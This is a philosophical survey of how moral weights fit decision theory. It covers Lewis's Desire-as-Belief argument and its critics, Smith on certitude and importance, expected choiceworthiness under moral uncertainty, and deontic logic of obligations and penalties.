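Campbell charges Lewis with begging the question. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good, so by Lewis's thesis V(H) = 1, and by the same reasoning V(not H) = 0. From this and Jeffrey's formula Campbell derives that the desirability of A is the probability of H given A. Since the thesis equates the desirability of A with P(A is good), it follows that

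P(A is good) = P(H | A)

So a credence in "A is good" is a credence conditional on A. Learning A does not change such a credence, and independence therefore always holds. Campbell concludes that Lewis was not justified in treating A and "A is good" as propositions whose probabilities can change separately.

But no ordinary proposition can behave as Campbell's equation requires. Suppose that some proposition X always has the same probability as H given A, and that the agent then learns "A or X". The probability of H given A stays the same, because A already implies "A or X". But the probability of X goes up, provided that X had some chance of being true and "A or X" wasn't already certain, so the two probabilities no longer match. Lewis published a general result of this kind in 1976, in work on conditionals, and Campbell foresees that Lewis would appeal to it. Campbell replies that this would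 be a different argument and that the result is controversial. The argument isn't very different, though, since Lewis used this same update in 1996.

Hájek and Pettit drop the assumption that "A is good" always expresses the same proposition. Lewis's thesis requires a single proposition that works for every rational agent in every state of mind, whereas Hájek and Pettit require only that each state of mind has some proposition that works for it. "Good" would then be indexical, like "here", which picks out different places for different speakers. In the example with four cells, "A is good" would express one proposition before the news and another afterwards, and the second could have a probability of 1/2.

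Lewis anticipated this and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire we can find some proposition with a matching probability, but nothing entitles us to read that proposition as "A is objectively good". Hájek and Pettit reply that several ethical theories independently imply such a shift. On the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, someone who calls a prospect good is saying that she approves of it, so what she says depends on her attitudes. Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own credences. If her credences change, so does the property that "right" stands for. The same is true of a non-consequentialist who must avoid harming anyone herself, whatever others do, because she too must consider how likely each option is to cause harm.

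If "good" means only "approved by me", two people who seem to disagree about whether something is good are each reporting only whether they approve of it. Hájek and Pettit don't find this a decisive objection, because people who assume they are alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has made a mistake.

The subjectivist version of the reply has a worse drawback for moral weights, because a belief that I approve of honesty to a certain degree only describes how much I care about honesty and can't explain it. The version that uses "right" does better, because what is good stays fixed and only the agent's expectations change. Hájek and Pettit suggest that their reply may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view, since he presumably wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on them.

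### Whether learning A changes the desirability of A

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, reject line 3 of Lewis's argument. Their case rests on the tautology, the proposition that is true in every possible world. Being told that Ann will either survive or not survive is no news, and Jeffrey accordingly gave the tautology a constant desirability, by convention 0. His formula then implies

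V(A) × P(A) + V(not A) × P(not A) = 0

Suppose that our friend Ann has fallen overboard, and that the gap in desirability between her surviving and her drowning is 20. As her chances improve, the numbers change as follows:

| Chance that Ann survives | Desirability of her surviving | Desirability of her drowning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | −10 |
| 90% | 2 | −18 |
| 99% | 0.2 | −19.8 |

When we become certain that Ann will survive, the desirability of her surviving reaches 0. So learning A generally does change the desirability of A, and Invariance is false in the theory Lewis was using. This fits the reading of desirability as news value, since being told something you already took for granted isn't good news. It also fits the economists' practice of measuring a desire by what someone would give up to satisfy it. We would give up a great deal to have Ann rescued, but nothing once we know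 that she is safe.

Lewis thought that the anti-Humean was committed to Invariance anyway. A fully specific possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, so we value it by that hypothesis rather than by our own opinions. He says that if pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer forever, that would be good, although he gives the possibility hardly any credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a possibility specific enough for this argument would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone who believes that rain tomorrow would be good need not accept that there are any propositions about their own goodness.

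In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) model each possible world as a pair consisting of a complete set of non-evaluative facts and a complete set of evaluative ones. If the two are probabilistically independent and the agent learns only non-evaluative facts, Desire-as-Belief and Invariance are compatible. For example, if the probability that A is good is 1/2, it remains 1/2 after the agent learns A. Learning "A or A is good" can make the two principles conflict because that proposition mixes fact and value. Where facts are evidence about value, Bradley and List would give up Invariance, since it is then no surprise that learning A changes our evaluation of A.

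That last step is doubtful. As Piller points out, the desirability of Agatha's death already reflects what her death would indicate about the economy, so learning of it requires no further adjustment. In general, if each world keeps its value whatever the agent learns, Jeffrey's formula implies Invariance. V(A) is an average over the worlds in which A is true, and learning A only rules out worlds that the average never included. Bradley and Stefánsson get a different result because they hold the tautology's desirability at 0, which means re-measuring every world after each piece of news. They mention the alternative of letting it vary but set it aside. Lewis's proof works under that alternative.

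Their reply therefore depends on a convention about the zero of the scale, and it has an awkward consequence for the word "good". When Ann is safely back on board, her survival has a desirability of 0. If desirability is tied to goodness, her survival is now neutral, although nobody would say that it had stopped being good. Bradley and Stefánsson, who find this worry indirectly in Weintraub and Daskal, answer that the *ranking* of worlds can be objective and fixed while the numbers that represent it change. In the table the gap stays at 20 throughout, and only gaps matter for choice. But "good to degree 10" then has to mean something like "better than expected by 10".

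### More than two degrees of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson don't think that refuting Lewis's argument saves his version of the thesis. Suppose that Bob has fallen overboard as well, and that we care about him as much as about Ann. If we are 99% certain that it would be good if Ann survived, then by the thesis the desirability of her surviving is 0.99. But we want both of them to survive about twice as much as we want Ann to survive, so the thesis would require a probability of about 1.98 that it would be good if both survived.

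To keep the credences between 0 and 1, we would have to be less confident that saving Ann is good than that a fair coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, we couldn't be more confident that saving any one of them is good than that a fair die will land on six. A defender might instead deny that saving both friends is much better than saving Ann alone. But suppose our credence is 0.9 that saving Ann is good and 0.95 that saving both is good, and letting both drown is worth 0. Then we should prefer saving Ann for certain to a 94% chance of saving both and a 6% chance of saving neither, and rationality surely doesn't require that preference.

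"Twice as desirable" has a meaning here because Lewis's thesis fixes both ends of the utility scale, at "certainly not good" and "certainly good". If the zero were arbitrary, the phrase would mean nothing. Given those ends, saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann if we are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither.

The case of Ann and Bob also rules out a reply based on causal decision theory. Lewis's proof doesn't apply in that theory because invariance fails there, as Newcomb's problem shows. A reliable predictor has put a million pounds in a closed box only if he expects the chooser to leave a second box, containing a thousand pounds, untouched. If she is 50% confident that the million is there, she values taking both boxes at about 501,000 pounds. If she then learns that she will take both, that value falls to little more than a thousand.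 Even without Lewis's proof, though, saving two friends has about twice the value of saving one, and no probability can be twice 0.99.

Being sure that something is good is different from thinking it very good, and a single credence can't represent both. Broome's thesis distinguishes them. We can be almost certain that the world is good to degree 1 if only Ann survives, and equally certain that it is good to degree 2 if both do, and the desirabilities are then about 1 and 2. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula. If every world in Gᵢ has desirability i, then averaging the desirabilities of the worlds where A is true gives the same result as averaging their degrees of goodness.

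If the tautology stays at 0, learning that Ann survives changes the desirability of her surviving. But conditionalisation on A can't change any probability that is already conditional on A, so only the left side of Broome's equation changes. Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by letting the contents of the value propositions change. At even odds, the worlds in which Ann survives are good to degree 10. When we learn that she has survived, the same worlds are good to degree 0, so "the world is good to degree 10" is no longer true in them. The amended thesis, Desire-as-Expectation*, defines Gᵢ as the set of worlds that have desirability i on the agent's *current* desirability function.

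Shifting contents also make room for a many-level version of Lewis's original idea, as they argue at the end of *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*:

V(A) = sum over i of i × P(A is good to degree i)

One way to reconcile this with Broome's thesis is to equate the probability that A is good to degree i with the probability that the world is good to degree i given A. Broome rejects this because of Lewis's result about conditionals. But that result assumes that propositions keep their contents when the agent learns something, which is not true of value propositions on this account.

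Piller reaches a similar view by treating degrees of goodness as expectations. If your credence in rain rises from 1/2 to 3/4, you stop being certain that your credence is 1/2 and become certain that it is 3/4. This doesn't break the rules of learning, because the credence you are certain about has itself changed. He thinks even objective value works this way, since a lottery ticket becomes more valuable when it turns out to be the winning one.

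### What this means for moral weights

Lewis's argument, with the case of Ann and Bob, shows that we can't set a moral weight by making the strength of the agent's motive equal or proportional to her credence that an act is wrong. We can use an expectation of goodness instead, and nobody in the debate has shown that this conflicts with decision theory.

But Desire-as-Expectation*, the version that follows from decision theory, puts no limit on what an agent may care about. It defines a world's degree of goodness as the desirability the agent gives that world, so anyone whose desires obey Jeffrey's formula satisfies the thesis, however little morality matters to her. For example, the job applicant, whose lie is worth 30 − 10k to her, satisfies it for any value of k.

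To get a definite k out of her beliefs, we need a measure of value that is independent of her desires. Piller distinguishes the two measures and takes the anti-Humean to hold that if a rational agent is certain that A has a given value, she desires A to that degree. The exchange rate between honesty and personal gain would then be something for the applicant to have beliefs about. If she is 50% confident that the correct rate is 1 and 50% confident that it is 5, the expected value of the lie is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) = 0, the same as for telling the truth. (This assumes that we can measure both possibilities on one scale.)

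Bradley and Stefánsson argue that even if rationality requires her desires to match these beliefs, that wouldn't refute the Humean. Desire-as-Belief and its successors are about *rational* agents. If they were about people in general, ordinary experience of confused and wayward desires would refute them. Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the Humean theory, allows that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires, as long as it remains possible to have the beliefs without the desires. Conversely, the anti-Humean can respond to the failure of Lewis's thesis by proposing another connection, such as Broome's. If an agent's value propositions shift along with her desires, the anti-Humean can still say that a change in her beliefs changed the desires.

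The dispute also doesn't settle whether there are objective moral truths. Lewis thought that if belief in certain propositions necessarily went with desire, some of those propositions would presumably be true, and these would be the objective truths of ethics. Bradley and Stefánsson object that all of them might be false or, as Graham Oddie has suggested, indeterminate. The formulas also leave "good" open to interpretation. A subjectivist can read "A is good" as "A would satisfy my considered desires", and may well think that an ideally rational person wants things to the degree that she expects them to satisfy her. If Lewis's proof had succeeded against every thesis of this kind, it would have been as much a problem for subjectivists as for objectivists.

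If the applicant is certain that the correct rate is 5 but gives honesty a weight of 1, an anti-Humean who calls her irrational must add to the axioms the principle that her desires ought to follow her beliefs about value. A Humean can also accept that principle, but will insist that she has the belief and lacks the motive.

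## Certainty, importance and strength of motivation

Few people are as certain as that job applicant about how much honesty is worth relative to personal gain. We are surer of some moral judgements than of others. Someone may have no doubt that it is wrong to keep a friend waiting at lunch. The same person may have serious doubts about whether eating meat is wrong, but think that if it is, it is very wrong. A single moral weight has to reflect both the person's confidence and the seriousness of the wrong.

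Smith (2002), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation*, distinguished three ways in which evaluative judgements vary:

- *Certitude* is how confident someone is in the judgement.
- *Importance* is how good or bad she judges the thing to be.
- *Robustness* is how stable her confidence is when she gets new information.

Suppose two people are both 90% confident that eating meat is wrong, one after years of thought and the other after a single persuasive lecture. Their judgements differ in robustness, but they should be equally motivated today. Confidence and importance do affect how strongly someone should be motivated, and neither always matters more. According to Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, Smith took it to be common sense that great confidence about something minor sometimes outweighs faint confidence about something major, and sometimes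 the reverse.

### Smith's argument against non-cognitivism

Smith used these distinctions against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are desires or similar states, not beliefs. Non-cognitivism seems to make moral weights easy to explain. If judging that lying is wrong just is being against lying, then the judgement is already a motive, and the strength of that motive is the moral weight.

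But Smith argued that desires have too little structure to represent certitude, importance and robustness separately. A desire has only a strength, which can be more or less stable over time. Stability can represent robustness, but strength must then represent both certitude and importance. The person in the lunch example would have a weak desire to be punctual, because lateness is a minor wrong, and a weak desire not to eat meat, because she doubts that it is wrong. The two desires would not show that she is sure about lateness and unsure about eating meat.

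Cognitivists, who think moral judgements are beliefs, don't have this problem, because someone can believe, with any degree of confidence, that an act is slightly or very bad. *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists* (Ridge 2003) summarises Smith's own version. On this version, to think an act desirable is to believe that you would advise yourself to do it if you were free of cognitive limitations and rational failings. You can be more or less sure of this, and you can believe that your idealised self would care about it a lot or a little.

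Smith considered a repair on which valuing something means desiring to desire it. This provides two strengths, that of the higher-order desire and that of the desire you want to have. The first could represent certitude and the second importance. Smith objected that the reverse assignment would be just as good. Besides, a desire you merely want to have doesn't motivate you, and if only the higher-order desire does, certitude will always outweigh importance.

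### Beliefs about an ideal adviser

Lenman and Ridge replied that non-cognitivists can treat moral judgments as consisting partly of beliefs. On Ridge's account, someone who calls an act desirable expresses both approval of doing whatever a certain kind of adviser would recommend and an ordinary belief that this adviser would recommend the act. Certitude is how confident she is in that belief, and importance is how strongly she thinks the adviser would favour the act.

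Ridge still counts this as non-cognitivism because the speaker's own attitudes determine what kind of adviser she has in mind. Some people might want a fully informed adviser and others an altruistic or devout one. Ridge mentions the Muggletonians, a religious sect that thought knowledge and reason were harmful. Richard Holton has argued that they would have regarded fully informed versions of themselves as something like Satan, although they understood moral language perfectly well.

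Lenman imagines an adviser who is an improved version of himself. He is quite sure that Improved Lenman would like him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether Improved Lenman thinks it is time he got married. Besides certitude and importance, Lenman's account includes how much he actually wants to do the act and how much he wants to do what his improved self would wish. These measure how much he cares about following his own judgements.

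In the model U = S + k × M, M can combine certainty and importance, while k represents the strength of the agent's desire to act morally. Suppose the job applicant thinks there is an 80% chance that her ideal adviser would oppose her lie with strength 10, and a 20% chance that the adviser wouldn't mind. We can then set M to 0.8 × (−10) = −8. Since the lie gains her 30, she tells it if k is below 3.75. If she becomes certain that the adviser would object, the threshold falls to 3.

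Lenman considers the objection that this leads to a regress. The desire to follow an improved self seems to be an evaluative judgement too, so it would need an improved self's approval. He answers that a cleverer and better-informed Lenman would still want him to follow clever and well-informed advice, so the desire would have the approval it needs.

Uncertainty about which adviser to follow is harder to explain. A person torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism may be sure what each adviser would say but not which one is ideal. Lenman lets her have several advisers, and more or less confidence that they would endorse one another's advice. Ridge doubts that ordinary people have degrees of confidence about their conception of the good itself. But most of the literature on moral uncertainty is about doubt between whole moral theories, so Ridge would have to explain much of it away.

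### Certitude without beliefs

Other non-cognitivists look for a second dimension in the attitude itself. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any version of non-cognitivism with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can also answer Smith. The problem concerns sentences like "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong." You can accept this sentence without disapproving of lying, so non-cognitivists need to explain what "lying is wrong" means when it doesn't express disapproval.

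One way for a non-cognitivist to represent both certitude and importance is to give the attitude more internal structure. Suppose that judging lying wrong means favouring blame for it. How strongly you favour blame could represent certitude, and how severe the blame is could represent importance. But Smith's objection to higher-order desires threatens this version too. If only the strength of your attitude moves you, strongly favouring mild blame will always motivate you more than weakly favouring severe blame. The severity of the blame must also affect your motivation, and a non-cognitivist needs to explain how.

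In *Attitudinal ambivalence*, Makins (2021) proposes that moral doubt is ambivalence, the degree to which someone has conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. Suppose Ann's attitudes favour an act with strength 10 and oppose it with strength 8, while Ben's favour it with strength 2 and don't oppose it at all. Both favour the act with a net strength of 2, but only Ann is torn. Smith's list of strength and stability therefore leaves out ambivalence.

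Being torn may not be the same as being in doubt. Someone who has made two promises and can keep only one may be deeply torn between them, yet certain that both are binding. Makins's account needs some way to separate this kind of conflict from uncertainty.

Psychological experiments raise a different difficulty for non-cognitivism. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril argue in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism* that whatever the non-cognitivist identifies with certitude must behave like certitude in real people, and in particular should behave like probability. If you are 70% confident that you will get tea and certain that you will get either tea or coffee but not both, you should be 30% confident that you will get coffee. But wanting tea to degree 70 doesn't commit you to wanting coffee to degree 30.

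Cohen and colleagues gave 355 people dilemmas with two mutually exclusive answers, such as whether their country would admit refugees from Africa or send them back. Each person saw only one answer to each dilemma and used a slider, scored from 0 to 100, to show how much they believed it, wanted it or considered it appropriate. For each dilemma, the researchers added the average scores for the two answers and measured how far the total was from 100. The average distance was about 7 for beliefs, 17 for desires and 11 for moral judgements. The distance for moral judgements differed significantly from the distance for desires but not from the distance for beliefs.

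This is some evidence against identifying certitude with strength of desire. It is weaker evidence against Makins, because the strengths of ambivalent attitudes can also be made to add up to 100. If someone's attitudes favour an act with strength 7 and oppose it with strength 3, we could call her 70% in favour of doing it and 30% in favour of not doing it. The question was also ambiguous. A participant who gave an act 70 for appropriateness could have meant either that she was fairly sure it was right or that she thought it moderately good, so the experiment may not have separated certitude from importance.

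In a further study, people's desires became more like probabilities when the dilemmas were moral ones, and correlated with their moral judgements. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a challenge even to accounts like Ridge's. But a link between moral judgement and desire is what non-cognitivists would expect. (It would also fit a loose version of Desire-as-Belief, which Lewis refuted only as a claim about ideally rational agents.)

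### Multiplying certainty by importance

If certitude and importance can each outweigh the other, the obvious way to combine them is to multiply. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule of this kind, maximising expected choiceworthiness, as the default for people who are unsure which moral theory is true:

EC(A) = sum over theories T of P(T) × c_T(A)

Here P(T) is the agent's credence in theory T, and c_T(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to T. Suppose you are deciding whether to eat a steak. You have a credence of 0.9 in a theory on which eating it is worth +5, since it is pleasant and harms nobody who counts morally, and a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which eating it is gravely wrong, at −100. Both theories assign 0 to not eating it. The expected choiceworthiness of eating it is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−100) = −5.5, so you should not eat it, even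 though you are 90% confident that eating it is not wrong.

People reason in much the same way when they wear a seat belt on a journey that will almost certainly be safe. But enough confidence in the more permissive theory can outweigh the higher stakes under the stricter one. If your credence in the stricter theory falls to 0.04, the expected choiceworthiness of eating the steak is 0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 100 = 0.8, and you may eat it. If you simply followed the most likely theory, you could eat it in both cases, however bad it was according to the other theory.

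### Comparing theories

The calculation assumes that +5 on one theory and −100 on the other are on the same scale. But the unit of each theory's scale is only a convention. If we measure the stricter theory in units ten times as large, eating the steak scores −10 on that theory instead of −100. The expected choiceworthiness of eating it then rises to 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, so you may eat it, although the theory hasn't changed.

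*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) calls this the Scale Problem. It arises even between theories that agree about what kind of thing has value. For example, two people may agree that benefits to the worse off matter more but disagree about how much more. Theories that disagree about the nature of value also face what Makins calls the Reference Problem. A theory about rights doesn't specify how much welfare a right is worth, and there may be no third theory for converting one into the other. Calculating expected choiceworthiness therefore requires exchange rates between moral theories, in addition to k.

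In *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, Nissan-Rozen (2011) concludes that a consistent account should use only credences in comparative judgements, such as "leaving the steak is morally better than eating it", and no degrees of moral value. This avoids comparing scales but removes importance from the calculation. His attempt to build such an account on Savage's decision theory led to a result he describes as problematic.

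### When an unlikely theory decides everything

Even with a common scale, an unlikely theory can dominate the calculation if it considers the stakes high enough. If your credence in the stricter theory is only 0.01, but it gives eating the steak −1,000, the expected choiceworthiness is 4.95 − 10 = −5.05. For any credence above zero, some finite penalty is large enough to settle the matter. Makins calls this swamping. (Infinite values cause the separate problem that the sum may be undefined.)

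*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. The robot can see a collapsed person in the room on the right. The door to the room on the left is closed, and there is a 50% chance that four people are inside. A utilitarian theory favours the left room because the robot would save two people there on average. A deontological theory requires the robot to help the person it can see.

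| | Utilitarian theory (credence 0.99) | Deontological theory (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of the theory with a credence of 0.01. Szabo and colleagues suggest replacing the average with the median, weighted by credence. Here the median is −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left. They prove that low-credence theories can never dominate in this way under the median rule.

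The median rule avoids swamping, but it loses most of the sensitivity to stakes that made multiplication attractive. In the original steak example, the median value of eating the steak is +5 whether the stricter theory gives it −100 or −1,000,000, so no degree of importance can outweigh your 90% confidence. Szabo and colleagues also propose a trimmed average, which discards extreme valuations before averaging the rest. This keeps some sensitivity to the stakes but only partly prevents swamping.

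### Taking the values from the agent

Makins thinks that the scale problem and swamping have the same source. Both arise within what he calls the Analogical View, on which we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. He accepts that view, but thinks expected choiceworthiness applies it wrongly because it uses the value that each *theory* assigns to an option. Decision theory normally uses the agent's own preferences. Makins therefore asks how much she would desire the option on the supposition that the theory is true:

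ED(A) = sum over theories T of P(T) × d(A | T)

The quantity d(A | T) is a compromise between the theory's requirements, the agent's self-interest and anything else she cares about. Suppose that even if the stricter theory were true, you would want to avoid eating the steak only to degree 25. The expected desirability of eating it is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−25) = 2, so you eat it, even though its moral value according to the stricter theory may be −100.

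All the values are now strengths of one person's desires, so there is no need to convert one theory's units into another's. The formula also works for theories that don't assign numbers. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid bearing false witness but don't specify how bad it is. Someone deciding whether to tell a friend that he sings terribly can still suppose that the commandment is binding and consider how much she would then want to be honest.

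Richard Bradley has argued that comparing desires across suppositions is confused. He treats a supposition as a standpoint from which we evaluate options, and holds that we can compare options only from within a single standpoint. Makins replies that we have no trouble comparing beliefs across suppositions, and that Bradley himself gives the example of wanting to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is rainy.

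The beach example doesn't settle the matter, since we can read it as two separate comparisons between going and staying at home, one for each kind of weather. To put both on a single scale, we could find the chance of sun at which a person is indifferent between going and staying. The same method would work for moral theories if we already knew what the person would choose when unsure which theory is true. But Makins's formula was supposed to guide those choices. He therefore needs the strengths of her suppositional desires to be psychologically real, which he takes them to be, and accessible to her before she chooses.

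His formula also gives less guidance than expected choiceworthiness. Under it, how seriously someone should take a 10% chance that eating meat is gravely wrong depends on how much she would care if it were. In effect, k can be different for each theory, and the formula lets her give a theory a low k *because* it is demanding. Makins accepts this, since he is concerned only with instrumental rationality, which means choosing suitable means to one's ends. MacAskill and colleagues ask what a rational person would prefer if she were also morally conscientious. Because these questions differ, the two formulas can give different results for the steak without contradicting each other.

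### Starting from the agent's motives

The approaches discussed so far all start with a moral judgement or theory, and their difficulty is finding how strong the corresponding motive is. In *Moral Desirability and Rational Decision*, Lumer (2010) works in the opposite direction, building moral value out of what the individual already cares about. He holds that acting morally should nearly always be rational in decision-theoretic terms.

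Lumer uses multi-attribute utility theory, which divides a person's overall utility into contributions from separate attributes, much as the flat-hunter scored size, location and rent. He equates moral desirability with several suitable components of this utility function. Suppose one of them is the job applicant's sympathy for the other candidates, on which her lie scores −12. This value does not need to be turned into a motive, because it was one of her motives from the start.

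Her moral motivation may still be too weak. The lie gains her 30, so its overall utility is 18 and she tells it. Lumer therefore adds a second part to his theory, in which institutions, above all socially valid moral norms, provide further motivation. If there is a norm against lying in job applications, and the prospect of other people's disapproval lowers the lie's utility by another 20, to −2, she tells the truth.

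This separates two roles that a moral weight was supposed to play. Components of the applicant's utility function determine what is morally desirable, and the norms help to ensure that she acts on it. Lumer criticises theories that derive morality from rational cooperation because they aim too directly at making moral action rational and have no moral desirability function. But when disapproval tips the balance, it works through S, not M, so the applicant behaves better without caring any more about the other candidates. Lumer's approach also needs a criterion for which components are suitable. Sympathy is plausibly suitable and spite isn't, but the strengths of these motives can't distinguish them.

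### The unmoved agent

Suppose the applicant says, apparently sincerely, that her lie would be wrong, but this doesn't motivate her at all. On Smith's theory, she can believe the lie would be wrong without being motivated, but she is to that extent irrational, since a rational person's motives respond to both certitude and importance.

Lenman says that non-cognitivists will count her as judging the lie wrong only if she cares at least a little. But she may care more about other things, in which case her failing is weakness of will. Lenman can make sense of this because his account separates how much she cares from how important she thinks the matter is. A simpler non-cognitivism that equates importance with the strength of her desire can't make sense of it, because it implies that if she is barely moved, she thinks the lie barely wrong.

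Under the rule proposed by MacAskill and colleagues, she should not lie if a conscientious person with her beliefs would prefer to tell the truth, whatever she herself prefers. Makins does not consider her instrumentally irrational. He notes that his proposal is compatible with weak motivational internalism, on which a moral judgement always provides some motivation, though other motives can override it. On strong internalism, which J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, the motivation is overriding, so nobody could judge the lie wrong and remain unmoved. Swamping would also return, because anyone who supposed a high-stakes theory was true would have desires as extreme as its demands. Makins thinks a strong internalist should be willing to accept this.

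Lumer's definition seems to exclude her in a different way. If no component of moral desirability counts against the lie, the lie isn't morally undesirable by her own function. When she calls it wrong, she could still mean that it violates a social norm, and fear of disapproval might then keep her honest.

We can't tell from her choices alone which description is right, because they reveal only the product k × M, which is 0 if either k or M is 0. We would also need other evidence, such as whether she blames other people for lying and whether she feels guilty after lying herself.

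## Prohibitions as penalties, obligations as demands to act

When the job applicant decides whether to lie, a penalty for lying and an equal credit for honesty have the same effect, because only the gap between her options matters. Similarly, in standard deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, an obligation to do something is a prohibition on not doing it. This suggests that a moral term could consist entirely of penalties or entirely of bonuses without losing anything, but this holds only while the agent's duties are fixed.

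### Choosing which duties to have

Suppose Clara has promised to help a friend move house. Her utility function could add 10 for keeping the promise or subtract 10 for breaking it. Either way, keeping the promise gains 10 relative to breaking it, so she makes the same choice.

Suppose she hasn't promised anything yet and is considering a promise that she has a 90% chance of keeping. With the bonus, making the promise is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. With the penalty, it is worth 0.1 × (−10) = −1. The bonus gives her a reason to make as many promises as she can, even if nobody wants what she is promising. With the penalty, she should make a promise only if her other reasons for making it are worth more than 1.

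The bonus also gives an odd result if Clara promises to be in two places at once. She will keep one promise and break the other, for a score of 10, the same as if she had made only the promise she keeps. Making a promise she is certain to break therefore doesn't lower her score. With the penalty, it lowers her score by 10. But a pure penalty has a drawback too, since the safest way to avoid penalties is to have no duties, for example by never making promises and having no friends or children.

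A utility function can also include both a bonus b for keeping a promise and a penalty c for breaking it. If the chance of keeping the promise is r, making it adds r × b − (1 − r) × c to expected utility. With b = 1, c = 9 and r = 0.9, this is 0. Whether Clara keeps a promise she has already made depends only on b + c, which is 10 in all three versions. So if we measure her moral weight from how she treats her existing promises, we learn the sum but not how it divides into bonus and penalty.

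Duties to rescue raise the same problem, with information in place of promises. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar points out that somewhere in the world there is someone who will die in the next five minutes but whom you could save with a phone call. You have no duty to make the call, because you can't know whom to ring. He thinks duties not to harm don't depend on information in this way. If you kill someone and had no way of knowing that you would, you have still breached a duty, though you may be fully excused. Because duties to rescue do depend on information, an agent penalized for failing to rescue people can reduce her expected penalties by not finding out who needs help. A bonus for rescuing people would remove that incentive, but it would give her a reason to welcome emergencies.

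### When the agent does something else

A prohibition rules out one kind of act and leaves the rest open. If Clara must not lie to a friend about his singing, she may tell him the truth, change the subject or say nothing. An obligation to visit him in hospital rules out everything except visiting. If every alternative gets the same penalty of 10, phoning him is as bad as forgetting him. To represent the obligation properly, we need to rank the second-best acts, such as −3 for phoning, −6 for sending a card and −10 for doing nothing. Lies also differ in how bad they are, but they have something in common, while the alternatives to a visit may have nothing in common except that they aren't visits.

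Deontic logicians know a version of this problem as Chisholm's paradox. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. A straightforward translation into standard deontic logic makes these four statements contradictory, even though they seem compatible.

Osherson and Weinstein (2014), in *Deontic modality based on preference*, avoid the contradiction by defining obligation in terms of utility. They assign a number to every possible world. To find out whether an act is obligatory, we take the world most like the actual one in which the agent does it, and the world most like the actual one in which she doesn't. The act is obligatory if the first world has higher utility than the second, and permissible if it doesn't have lower utility. For a conditional obligation, we compare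 only worlds in which the condition is true. The following numbers make all four statements about Jones true:

| | He tells them he is coming | He doesn't tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Jones goes | 10 | 5 |
| Jones doesn't go | −5 | 0 |

Jones is at home and has told his neighbours nothing, so the actual world is worth 0. Going would raise this to 5, so he ought to go. If he goes, he ought to tell them, because that would raise the value to 10. He ought to keep quiet if he stays, since telling them would lower the value from 0 to −5. A flat penalty for staying at home could not represent this obligation to keep quiet.

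Osherson and Weinstein place no limits on the utilities, so whatever follows in their logic follows however an agent weighs her duties. For example, an obligatory act is always permissible, and no act is both obligatory and forbidden. More inferences hold if we assume that the most similar world never differs from the actual one in more respects than it has to. Suppose you ought to keep an appointment, and failing to feed your baby would be worse than failing to keep it. Then you ought to feed your baby. And if going would oblige Jones to tell his neighbours, and he does go, he ought to tell them. (Osherson and Weinstein also use "weights", but theirs measure how much each fact matters to the similarity between worlds, not moral importance.)

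Other inferences can fail whatever those weights are. A medical team ought to give an anaesthetic and make an incision, but it doesn't follow that the team ought to make an incision. Suppose doing both is worth 100, doing neither is worth 0, and cutting without an anaesthetic is worth −50. If the team has done neither, doing both would improve things, but making only the incision would make them worse. A separate bonus for the incision would reward the team for cutting a patient who is awake. Similarly, standard deontic logic allows the inference from an obligation to give to the Red Cross to an obligation to either give to the Red Cross or pinch the cat, but you may have the first obligation without the second.

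Two obligations also don't always imply an obligation to do both. In Osherson and Weinstein's example, someone ought to spend Saturday morning at the office, because people are waiting for her work, and also ought to spend it with her children. Suppose the penalty is 10 for failing her colleagues and 12 for failing her children. She should stay with her children, but her options differ by only 2, just as they would if the penalties were 0 and 2. The other 10 is common to both options, so it cancels. Penalties for failing people she can't help whatever she does cancel for the same reason.

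Many moral philosophers think that something remains after the penalty of 10 cancels. One of Lazar's commitments is that even a permissible act can wrong someone and so call for a response such as an apology. A utility function can represent this only through other choices. The penalty gave her a reason not to take on both duties, and her failure may give her a reason to apologise on Monday.

### Doing and allowing

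Lazar is a deontologist, which means that he thinks it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best outcome and sometimes permissible not to. Like many deontologists, he holds that duties not to harm people are more demanding than duties to help them. As in the case of Alice and Bob, a single penalty for each death can't represent this, however large it is. We need one coefficient for deaths the agent causes and another for deaths she allows:

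M = −(a × deaths caused + b × deaths allowed)

If a = 30 and b = 10, killing one person to save two scores −30 and refusing scores −20, so she should refuse. If she could save four, refusing would score −40, and she should kill. The two options balance when the number of lives she could save equals a/b. If the moral weight k is 1, she should sacrifice up to 30 units of her other concerns to avoid killing someone, but only up to 10 to save someone. The coefficient b also applies when the cause of death is a disease or a flood, unlike an agent-relative penalty, which separates Alice's killings from Bob's.

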